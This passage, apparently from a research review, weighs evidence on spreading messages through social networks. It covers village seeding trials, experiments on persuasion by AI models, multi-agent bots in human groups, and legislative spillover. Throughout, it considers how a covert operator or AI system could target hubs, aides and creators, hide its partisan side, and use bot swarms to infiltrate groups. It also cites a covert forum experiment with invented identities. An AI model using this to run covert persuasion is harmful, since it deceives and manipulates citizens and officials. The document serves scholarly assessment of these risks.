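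Airoldi and Christakis found that nomination was discernibly more efficient for 34 of the 117 outcomes, and for these it reduced the share of households that had to be treated by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Many households received fewer than the planned 22 visits. When the researchers counted households as treated only if they had received at least 15 visits, nomination was more efficient for 93 outcomes, but the average reduction fell to 2.9 points.

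These averages overstate the method's advantage, because each covers only the outcomes for which nomination did better. A fairer figure is the average for untreated households, which covers 113 outcomes regardless of whether nomination did better. Nomination reached the same level of adoption among those households while treating 1.5 percentage points fewer households. The villages had 57 participating households on average, so 7.4 points is about four households, 2.9 points is fewer than two, and 1.5 points is less than one. The gain was larger when workers visited only 5 or 10 per cent of households, which is also when choosing seeds well would matter most to someone with a small budget.

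The standard for doing "about as well" as full treatment is also loose. A result meets it by being statistically indistinguishable from full treatment, which is easy when the data are noisy or the programme had little effect. For example, 68.7 per cent of people in untreated villages knew about treating diarrhoea with zinc, compared with 75.5 per cent in fully treated ones. A village could miss much of that 7-point gain without the difference being detectable. The programme had a clear effect on the treated households themselves for only 33 of the 117 outcomes. Nomination was discernibly better for 12 of those 33, with an average saving of 12.3 points. After the adjustment for visits, it was discernibly better for 27, with an average saving of 5 points.

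The trial's evidence that influence reaches beyond direct contacts is more interesting for network targeting. For 11 of the 44 practices, treating a household changed what its direct contacts did. For ten, the researchers also found an effect from treated households at least two ties away, such as friends of friends. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would produce about two such results. The effect weakened with distance.

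Airoldi and Christakis conclude that knowledge spread more readily than practices, but the two differed only slightly in their comparison of seeding methods. Nomination was discernibly better for 29 per cent of knowledge outcomes and 30 per cent of practices, with average savings of 7.7 and 7.0 points. A clearer difference is that practices gained more from treating a larger share of the village, as complex contagion would predict. Nomination also tended to have a greater advantage for outcomes that the programme changed easily, though the correlation was weak across all outcomes (0.20) and moderate among practices (0.44).

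### Reweighting trials that used random seeds

Researchers can also learn about friendship nomination from trials that didn't use it. Chin and colleagues note that random seeding sometimes picks the people nomination would have picked. In a trial that covers many villages, researchers can treat the villages where this happened as if their seeds had been nominated.

For example, in the five-person network from the first section, random seeding picks Ana one time in five, while nomination picks her three times in five. A village where random seeding picked someone in Ana's position therefore gets a weight of 3 in the estimate for nomination. Nomination picks Dev only one time in 20, so a village where random seeding picked someone in his position gets a weight of 1/4. The weighted average of the villages' outcomes estimates what nomination would have achieved.

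Chin and colleagues applied this to a trial that marketed crop insurance to farmers in 150 Chinese villages. They estimated that choosing seeds by nomination instead of at random would have lowered the share of households buying insurance by 4.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise because nomination could not have produced the actual seeds in 67 of the villages, where no one had named at least one of the seeds, and the rest carried only about as much information on nomination as 28 villages would have. A test suited to small samples gave a *p*-value of 0.10, so a difference at least this large would arise about 10% of the time if the two methods worked equally well.

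Their other case was a trial by Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) in 56 middle schools in New Jersey. In each of 28 schools, the researchers invited 20 to 32 randomly chosen students to join a programme that encouraged them to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict. Conflict fell more in schools where a larger fraction of these seeds were "social referents", the tenth of students whom others at their school most often named as someone they spent time with.

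That result favours popular seeds, but the reweighted estimate implies that nominated seeds would have led to 0.10 more conflict incidents per student than random ones, in schools that averaged 0.15. This is not enough to conclude that nomination makes bullying worse, because the *p*-value was 0.08 and a single school seems to carry about two thirds of the weight in the estimate for nomination. The finding about social referents is also uncertain. The number of referents in each school's group was random, but with only 28 schools, a few unusual ones could affect the result a lot.

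Chin and colleagues offer several reasons why nomination might fail even if friends do have more friends. The friends someone lists may not be the people whose example they follow when buying insurance. Popular people may also be harder to win over. The best seed may depend on how the behaviour spreads. If others copy what they see, it is someone many people watch, but if the seed has to tell people, it is someone who talks to many. Counting how often others name a person in a survey is a better measure of how many people watch them than of how many they talk to.

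### Asking who spreads news

Friendship nomination uses villagers' answers only to find people with more ties. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) asked villagers directly who would be good at spreading news, and called the people villagers named "gossips".

Their first trial covered 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. They interviewed up to 15 households in each village, then told three or five households about a raffle. Anyone who made a free call to a given number would win cash or a mobile phone. The prizes did not depend on how many people entered, so nobody had a reason to keep the news secret. Villages averaged 8.1 calls when the seeds were chosen at random, 6.9 when they were respected elders, and 11.7 when they were gossips.

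The difference between gossips and random seeds was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). Most villages made only a few calls and some made dozens, which makes averages unreliable. Some of the random seeds also happened to be gossips. Villages with at least one gossip among their seeds made 3.8 more calls on average than villages with none, an increase of 65 per cent (*p* = 0.04).

These results exclude one village, where one of the seeds had put up posters and 106 households called, about nine times the average for villages with gossips.

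The second trial tested reminders about monthly vaccination camps for children in the state of Haryana. The researchers recruited six people in each of 521 villages to receive the reminders and pass them on. In a quarter of the villages, these were the heads of random households. In each of the others, the researchers asked 17 random households who was good at spreading information ("gossips"), whom people trusted, or who was both, and approached the six people with the most nominations. An average of 18.1 children received at least one vaccine at each camp in villages with random seeds, compared with about 23 in villages with gossips, an increase of 27 per cent (*p* = 0.05). The results for trusted people and trusted gossips fell in between, and the researchers could not distinguish either group's results from those of gossips or, for most vaccines, from those of random seeds.

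Villagers can name good seeds even though they are poor at saying which of their neighbours know each other. Banerjee and colleagues show that they can do this without knowing the network. If news passes at random from neighbour to neighbour, along with the name of the person it started with, even distant listeners will often hear the names of people whose news travels far. The researchers proved that a listener who counts these names will eventually rank everyone correctly by how far their news tends to travel. In 33 villages with full network maps, the people whom villagers nominated ranked highly on this measure, even after the researchers allowed for their number of friends and whether they were leaders.

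The gossips' position in the network didn't explain all of their success. When the researchers controlled for it in the raffle trial, the advantage of having a gossip among the seeds hardly shrank, though the estimate became less precise. Villagers may also know who is talkative or whom others listen to, which a map of social ties doesn't show. An outsider who can ask 15 or 20 members of a community one question may therefore find better seeds than one who has stolen the community's contact lists.

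### Two farmers with shared contacts

Beaman and colleagues designed their trial in Malawi to test whether people need to hear about a new practice from more than one source before adopting it. The practice was pit planting, or sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. It raised the yields of trained farmers by an estimated 44 per cent, but hardly anyone in the 200 villages used it at the start. Government officers trained two farmers in each village, chosen by one of four methods, with 50 villages assigned to each method.

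In one group the officers chose as they normally would. For two others, the researchers simulated how the technique would spread on a map of who discussed farming with whom, and picked the pair that spread it best. The best pair was usually two central farmers with contacts in common if the simulation assumed that farmers needed two trained contacts, and one central farmer and one on the edge of the village if it assumed that one was enough. The fourth method also assumed that farmers needed two contacts, but replaced the map with the distance between homes, which is cheaper to collect.

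| How the two farmers were chosen | Average contacts of each | Villages where anyone else adopted by year 3 | Adoption rate in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By officers | 13.3 and 9.8 | 54% | 7.5% |
| Simulation, two contacts needed | 17.5 and 13.4 | 85% | 11.1% |
| Simulation, one contact needed | 16.6 and 6.7 | 73% | 8.1% |
| Simulation, distance between homes | 9.5 and 6.3 | 73% | 8.8% |

Choosing two central farmers worked best, and in year 2 its advantage over the officers' choices was statistically significant on both measures. By year 3 the adoption rates no longer differed significantly, partly because the data then covered only 141 villages. The results also didn't show a clear difference between choosing two central farmers and choosing one central and one peripheral farmer.

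The result for the cheap method fits poorly with the idea that central position is what matters. The farmers it selected were poorer and had fewer contacts than those the officers chose, yet by year 3 the technique had spread beyond them in more villages. One possible reason is that the two farmers were close to each other. About 10 per cent of households knew both, compared with 6 per cent for the pair of one central and one peripheral farmer and 18 per cent for the two central farmers.

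In nearly half of the villages where officers chose whom to train, nobody else in the survey had adopted pit planting after three years. This is hard to reconcile with simple contagion, under which a few more seeds, or enough time, should make up for poor targeting. Beaman and colleagues checked whether farmers had talked too little. Training a farmer raised the share of villagers who had discussed pit planting with that farmer by about 5 percentage points, which they calculate is enough for simple contagion to take off. To compare people in similar positions, they also identified the farmers each method would have chosen in villages where it wasn't used. People with two trained contacts were more likely to learn and adopt the technique than those with one.

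"Nobody else" is a slight exaggeration, because the surveys usually covered only about 30 households per village, including the trained farmers. If 2 per cent of a large village had adopted, a survey of 28 other households would miss all of them more than half the time. Some of the apparent failures may therefore have been very slow starts, although the difference matters little to anyone with a deadline.

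### From villages to political messages

In all of these trials, the people behind the message identified themselves and offered something useful. Seeds usually knew they were part of a programme, and many benefited from it. The Honduran seeds received free vitamins or chlorine, and the farmers in Malawi received training, plus a gift worth 8 dollars if they tried the technique in the first year. Even so, only 30 per cent of the trained farmers used it that year, and about 18 per cent of the people researchers approached in Haryana refused to take part. A covert operator would have to persuade people without this openness, and a seed who discovered the deception could warn the friends who were meant to hear the message.

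No one in these villages campaigned against vitamins, but a political message has opponents with their own hubs and gossips. It also reaches people, such as aides and journalists, whose work includes judging whether it deserves repeating. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that village elders made a similar judgement, passing on little about the raffle because they thought it frivolous.

Some differences could favour the operator. A rumour about a politician takes less effort to pass on than instructions for purifying water, and the Honduran results suggest targeting helps most with things people adopt easily. People can also forward a message online to hundreds of contacts, without the limit of four tickets. But a town or an online community is less isolated than a Honduran village, and a well-chosen seed adds less where people also hear about an issue from other sources.

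An operator would also find it hard to learn whether targeting had worked. Research teams with full access, honest surveys and dozens or hundreds of separate villages still disagree about whether nominated friends are better seeds than random people. A national electorate is a single connected network, so an operator targeting one would have no comparison group. An AI system could run many small campaigns in separate communities and compare the results, but it would need a reliable measure of what people had come to believe.

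## Experiments on AI persuasion and on messages passed through other people

Online experiments can measure people's beliefs much more directly than village trials. Researchers ask participants for an opinion, have them talk to an AI system, and ask again. These experiments give strong evidence that AI can persuade the first person in a chain, but much weaker evidence about whether that person then persuades anyone else.

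### How much a conversation changes opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale and talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. Averaged over all the versions tested, participants ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to the model's position than people no model had tried to persuade. The most persuasive of the leading models, a March 2025 release of GPT-4o, moved them by 11.8 points.

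A 10-point effect doesn't translate directly into votes, because it could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed sides. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked about voting intentions before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants, and a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The share of people who said they would vote for the model's candidate rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada it rose by 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. Americans probably had firmer opinions of their candidates, and people with firm opinions are also harder to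 move in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. An operator who only posts messages therefore loses part of the effect, as does a seed who forwards a message without discussing it.

Operators don't need the largest models to persuade people. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

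### AI against human persuaders

A campaign could also hire people to do the persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinions on British policy questions, relative to a non-political chat.

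| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

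AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to replies of about that length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive each group was. This is a correlation across only 13 groups, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether people weigh each claim or take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

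### How long the effect lasts

Most of the persuasive effect disappears within months. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after one month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the comparison with human persuaders, 2,782 people answered again after 5 to 10 months. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

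The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker in the American election. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference lasted for more than a month. They based this on the finding that people whose preferences moved further during the conversation still tended to be further from where they started. A direct comparison between people who had heard opposite arguments gave an estimate of 26 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

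An operator could limit fading by timing conversations for the week before a vote. Fading matters more if the message has to travel through other people, because each person has to pass it on before losing interest. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but these trials did not test that.

### Personalisation and accuracy

Tailoring messages to individuals did little to make them more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of personalising conversations, using participants' initial opinions, their reasons for holding them, and nine facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

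The Polish experiment had a more mixed result. Personalisation had no detectable effect on which candidate people said they would choose, but personalised conversations did more than non-personalised ones to raise supporters' intention to vote for Rafał Trzaskowski, one of the two candidates. Overall, these trials suggest that personal data inferred from someone's posts is more useful for choosing whom to approach than for writing the message. They do not test what an operator could do with private information, such as knowledge of a quarrel between an aide and a colleague.

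Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. The most persuasive instruction Hackenburg and colleagues tested told models to focus on facts and evidence, but only 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate under it, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a Llama model they told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Nature Asia (2025) reports that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries Lin's team studied.

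Participants rarely noticed the errors. In the comparison with human persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had lied (*r* = 0.05). A journalist or policy adviser would have more reason to check, and could stop trusting an operator after one false claim.

### Beyond paid participants

The people in these trials had signed up for paid surveys and gave the conversation their attention. In the 2025 experiments they could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so they probably found the discussion interesting. We can infer little from this about people who would never sign up, or about a busy official who gets an unexpected message from a stranger. The trials measure what happens once someone is willing to talk, and an operator may find it harder to get someone talking than to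 persuade them.

Knowing that the persuader is a machine may not protect people much. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, yet many still changed their views. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a model. The conversations weakened these beliefs about equally whether the researchers described the model as an AI tool or a human expert. Suspecting a political motive seems to protect people more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had reason to think ChatGPT was biased were harder to persuade about economic misconceptions. A covert operator would therefore have more reason to hide whose side an account is on than the fact that it is automated.

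Evidence is inconsistent on whether models change people's opinions in ordinary conversations, where nobody tells the model to persuade. In the voice conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a model without persuasive instructions shifted opinions in one direction. But *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that standard chats barely changed people's opinions, while the models' positions shifted a lot towards those of the people they were talking to. A widely used assistant could influence opinion without anyone intending it to, but these results do not show that it reliably does.

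One team tried covert persuasion outside a survey, using accounts run by language models to post more than 1,500 comments in a real online forum without telling users that the accounts were automated. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that some accounts took on invented identities and that the experiment ended before users and moderators objected. Its abrupt end and the lack of consent make it a poor basis for estimating persuasion, but it shows that such accounts could take part in a forum for long enough to gather data.

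### From agreeing to acting

Passing a message on is an action, and people often agree with something without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

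The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7 points. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but in both studies information affected opinions and signing differently.

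Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already supported it. If sharing a message works like signing a petition, an operator would do better to get well-connected supporters to share it than to convert well-connected opponents. This would also avoid the difficulty of winning over hubs, which the simulations of vaccine campaigns left out. However, signing takes little effort and is mostly invisible to friends. Arguing for an unpopular cause in front of colleagues is riskier, and it is not known whether a short conversation would be enough to get someone to do it.

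### Celebrities and content creators

An operator can also use an intermediary whom many people already follow. Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) tested this openly in Indonesia in *When Celebrities Speak*. They recruited 46 celebrities and organisations that agreed to let the researchers post messages about vaccination from their Twitter accounts on a random schedule.

The trial separated the effect of a celebrity's reach from the effect of the celebrity's name. Celebrities tweeted some messages themselves and retweeted others by ordinary users. When a follower retweeted either kind, that follower's own followers saw the original author's name, so they could tell that a celebrity was involved only if the celebrity was the author. They were far more likely to like or retweet messages with a celebrity's name on them. Citing a source for the health information made people less likely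 to pass a message on. The trial mainly shows that a trusted name helps a message spread, because the evidence that the campaign changed beliefs was only suggestive.

In *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded content creators between August and December 2024, and paid some of them for correct answers to quizzes about the creators' posts. Participants offered this payment took more liberal positions on policy around the time of the election. Creators who seldom discussed politics had a larger effect per political video than those who mostly discussed politics, and viewers found them more trustworthy.

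An operator might therefore gain more from one sympathetic cookery channel than from a well-known commentator. This fits two-step flow theory, in which effective opinion leaders tend to resemble their audience. But the creators in the experiment had chosen their own views, and their followers had months to get to know them. Neither trial tested a creator who repeats a message because an AI system persuaded them to.

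### Bots inside human groups

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether the position of a few bots in a network affects the whole group. They placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20, and each person had to pick a colour that none of their neighbours had. People could see only their neighbours' choices, so a group could get stuck when choices that worked locally prevented a solution for the whole network.

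In some groups the researchers added three simple bots, which sometimes chose at random. Bots that made a small number of random choices and occupied central positions reduced the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent. The random choices disrupted arrangements that looked fine locally but kept the group from finishing. People who had no direct tie to a bot also played differently with each other. This is a rare experiment in which both network position and indirect influence mattered. But the bots only had to help people reach a shared goal, and no one had an opinion to defend.

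More recent experiments use language models. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds, each time with a random partner. After each round, each partner saw the other's description and a score for how similar their two descriptions were. The researchers varied the share of AI agents in the group and measured how similar everyone's descriptions were at the end.

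| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | about 4% higher |

When agents were few, they tended to adopt human descriptions and helped the group agree, but people adopted the agents' descriptions when agents made up three quarters of the group. People had described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while groups dominated by agents settled on lists of triangles and squares. When agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 60.7 per cent of the words in the final descriptions but a smaller share of the underlying ideas.

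The agents did not need to coordinate to do this. They ran on the same model, so they began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. A set of accounts that use one model could pull a conversation in the same direction without communicating, much as the operators in Orlando's simulation mostly shared each other's posts before they knew who their teammates were. When Chen and colleagues told agents to keep their own wording, the agents had more influence on the group's ideas, but the group agreed less. The experiment also differs from politics because people care little about how a shape is described, and the group with the smallest share of agents contained only three of them.

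Bots can also influence a discussion by keeping it going. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes a four-day experiment with 221 students in online discussions, some of which included AI agents. In human-only discussions, 63 per cent of participants received no reply. This fell to 27 per cent with generic agents and 21 per cent with agents that had realistic personas. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot added new arguments to ten-minute discussions among about five people, even when the researchers disclosed that it was an AI. Both experiments had benign aims, but an operator could use accounts like these to earn goodwill by replying to people whom everyone else ignores, which may be an easy way to infiltrate a group.

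### Whether several agents persuade more than one

If people treat AI accounts as separate contacts, an operator could supply the reinforcement that complex contagion requires without persuading any more humans. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested this by having 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same regardless of how many agents made them.

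When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions towards their own position by 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while with a single agent, opinions shifted 0.16 points away from its position. Three agents were also more persuasive than one on video games, but not on self-driving cars. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some participants reacted against them. Each group had only about 30 people and several comparisons overlapped, so the advantage of three agents could easily be smaller than it looks.

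In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied 127 people in group chats with three AI agents. On factual questions, opinions changed most when all three agents opposed the participant throughout. But participants did not consistently move towards the agents' view. Some checked the claims and became more certain of their original view, especially if the agents sounded scripted or seemed to be working together. The experiment had no single-agent condition, so it cannot show how much the number of agents mattered.

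Agents might seem more convincing if one of them appears to change its mind. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants' attitudes changed more when they watched another AI agent accept the argument than when it remained unconvinced. But when agents in Lee and Lee's experiment switched sides one after another, some participants became more confident and others suspected the switches were orchestrated. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also describes earlier findings on conformity to AI agents as mixed. Three agreeing accounts may well persuade some people more than one would, but the evidence does not show that a swarm has the same effect as several trusted friends.

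### Whether persuaded people persuade others

None of the conversational trials above measured whether participants later persuaded anyone else. There seems to be no published trial in which AI persuades one person and researchers then measure the opinions of that person's friends. This is the largest gap in the experimental evidence on network targeting by AI, because network targeting, unlike messaging everyone, relies on the people it reaches to influence others.

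The closest experiment concerns whom people choose to listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people rated political statements as true or false on a five-point scale, saw three other responses, and revised their ratings. In some groups, one of the three responses came from a bot that gave accurate information in a style suited to the reader. Participants in these groups moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 in groups without a bot. Participants then chose three accounts to follow from a list of six, and about 70 per cent of those who had a bot in their group followed it at least once.

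Participants with a bot also seemed to follow more accurate people. The accounts they followed averaged 1.55 on a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4, compared with 2.02 in groups without a bot. To make the comparison fair, Proma and colleagues left out the most accurate account each person followed, which was the bot if they had chosen it. But this favours the groups with bots. Suppose someone always follows the three most accurate accounts, and the most accurate people available score 0, 1 and 2. Without a bot, they follow all three people, and leaving out the best gives an average of 1.5. With a bot, they follow the bot and the people who score 0 and 1, and leaving out the bot gives an average of 0.5. The average improves even though they choose accounts the same way. Some of the people available to follow had also become more accurate because they had seen bots themselves. The experiment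 is therefore good evidence that people will follow a helpful bot, but weak evidence that the bot changes which humans they follow.

The comparison with human persuaders allows a rough estimate of what onward persuasion might add. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. If each convert then discussed the policy with two opponents and had a 24 per cent chance of converting each, the lowest of the human rates, they would produce 0.48 new converts on average. Those would produce 0.23 more, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 1.9 converts for each person AI converted directly, including that person. Onward persuasion would therefore nearly double the number of conversions before dying out. For conversions to keep growing, each convert would need to have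 more than four such conversations.

These assumptions are generous in some respects. Some opponents would have changed their answers without any persuasion. The human persuaders were paid to argue, typically for about 15 minutes, and few people would do that unpaid for a policy they had opposed a week earlier. A person who repeats an AI system's case also loses the system's main advantage, because people would struggle to remember 37 claims or recite them at that speed. On the other hand, the persuaders and participants were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and a trusted colleague may need far less time to convince a minister.

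A trial designed like the village experiments could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit many separate groups of friends or colleagues, have an AI system talk openly to one randomly chosen member in half of the groups, and survey everyone else before and several weeks afterwards. To test targeting, they could also vary whether the AI spoke to a hub, a nominated friend or a random member. The trial would need many groups because any secondhand effect on friends is likely to be a few points at most.

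## Studies of access to decision makers through intermediaries

A legislature is easier to map than a town because members' parties and committee seats are public, directories list their senior aides, and there are few people to track. A member of the US House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent full-time staff, and one or two senior aides usually turn what the office hears about a bill into a recommendation.

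Members also deal with the same colleagues and lobbyists for years. A claim can therefore reach a member from several trusted people, but a source who misleads one office may lose access to many. Aides filter what reaches the member. A member's decision can also matter much more than a voter's, since one committee chair may be able to stop a bill and one voter almost never decides an election. An operator can identify the right person more easily than in a mass audience, but will probably find it harder to make that person listen and act.

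### Briefing one legislator to reach another

Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) reports two experiments roughly like the design at the end of the previous section, which tests whether persuaded people persuade others. The experiments used a human messenger and took place in the lower house of a Southern US state. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans Caucus met legislators one by one and gave them a short research report on each of four bills, picked at random from 16. Most legislators shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, so the random selection determined both whether a legislator was briefed on a given bill and whether an officemate was. Zelizer then checked which legislators cosponsored each bill, meaning they publicly signed on as supporters.

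The table gives estimates from an earlier version in Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018). The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. Without any briefing, legislators cosponsored 10.4 per cent of the bills.

| Who was assigned a briefing on the bill | Rise in cosponsorship (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator only | 4.5 | 1.9 |
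| The officemate only | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Both | 11.8 | 2.9 |

By these estimates, every ten cosponsors won through briefings led to about eight more among their officemates. Both numbers behind this ratio are very uncertain, and given their standard errors, the true figure could plausibly be anything from none to more than ten. The results also differed between the two experiments. According to Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials* (2018), briefing only a legislator's officemate had an effect on that legislator of 0.0 points in the first experiment and 6.4 in the second. In the second, this effect was larger than the effect on legislators who were briefed themselves (4.4 points), which suggests that chance played a part.

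The large effect of briefing both officemates would fit complex contagion, in which people need to hear from more than one source. If the two separate effects added up, a combined effect above 11.8 points would arise only about 5 per cent of the time. But the estimate for briefing both rests on 88 observations and depends on statistical adjustments for differences between bills and between legislators. Before those adjustments, legislators cosponsored 19.7 per cent of bills when both officemates had been briefed and 20.8 per cent when only the legislator had.

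Influence between officemates was slow. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer reports that the staffer gave the briefings in weeks five to eight of a session lasting about 14 weeks. Briefed legislators began to sign on to bills around week eight or nine, and their officemates around week ten or later. The effect on officemates was 8.6 points for bills that reached a vote of the whole chamber and 0.3 for bills that died in committee. Legislators may take little notice of a colleague's position until they have to take one themselves. The experiment can't show whether officemates discussed the bills or just saw a colleague's name on the list and added their own.

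The study was also an easy test for the messenger because the bills helped veterans, a cause popular with both parties. Nearly all the bills that came to a vote passed unanimously, so the extra cosponsors are very unlikely to have changed what became law. No legislator in the study shared a suite with a member of the other party, so the results don't show that a message could cross party lines.

### A spillover that disappeared

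Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested whether legislators respond to information about their own voters. They surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008, then sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote in line with opinion in their districts.

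A simple comparison would understate this effect if legislators shared the results with colleagues. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) reanalysed the votes, assuming that information passed between legislators with similar ideologies, and concluded that the total effect was about twice the original estimate.

Other researchers tried to replicate this and found a coding error that treated all legislators as equally similar in ideology. In Coppock's correction to *Information Spillovers* (2017), the best estimate is that receiving the results lowered support for the bill by 25 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 62.5 to a rise of 17.5) and that indirect exposure through colleagues lowered it by 15 points (from a fall of 32.5 to a rise of 20). Coppock withdrew the claim of spillover, but the intervals are too wide to rule spillover out.

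Zelizer's dissertation also describes a study by Rogowski and Sinclair, who used the random assignment of office space in Congress and found no consequential influence between neighbours. The legislators Zelizer studied had mostly chosen their officemates, who were often friends from nearby districts. Perhaps the results differ because people follow colleagues they trust, regardless of who has the office next door.

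Expertise also seems to affect a legislator's influence on colleagues. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*, studied members who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with these members began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. The best seed in a legislature may therefore change with the topic, which a ranking of members by number of friends would not show.

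### The same briefing from a lobbyist

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that in Zelizer's second experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues gave some legislators the same information as the caucus staffer. He had interned in the legislature and knew many members. The estimated effect of his briefings on cosponsorship was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1), compared with 4.0 points (3.1) for the staffer's.

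Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators find a nonpartisan staffer more credible than an outside advocate. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Neither the staffer's effect nor the gap of about 5 points between the two messengers is statistically distinguishable from zero. The raw gap was larger, at 13 points, partly because the staffer happened to be assigned two popular bills unusually often.

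The same paper covers three experiments in a Northern state, each with around 200 legislators, in which professional lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and asked for supportive tweets. In the first two, every legislator received the request, along with a research report on one of two programmes, chosen at random. The reports had no detectable effect. Legislators who received the report on a programme in two successive years were no more likely to support it publicly than those who received it in neither year. In the last experiment, the lobbyist contacted only about half of the legislators, and nobody in either half tweeted. Because few legislators tweeted in any group, tweets may have been a poor measure of private opinion.

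Lobbyists may do better with legislators' aides in a more relaxed setting. Camp and colleagues cite a study by Grose and co-authors in which lobbying an aide raised the legislator's public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner instead of meeting at the capitol. An AI system would need a human partner to host such a dinner.

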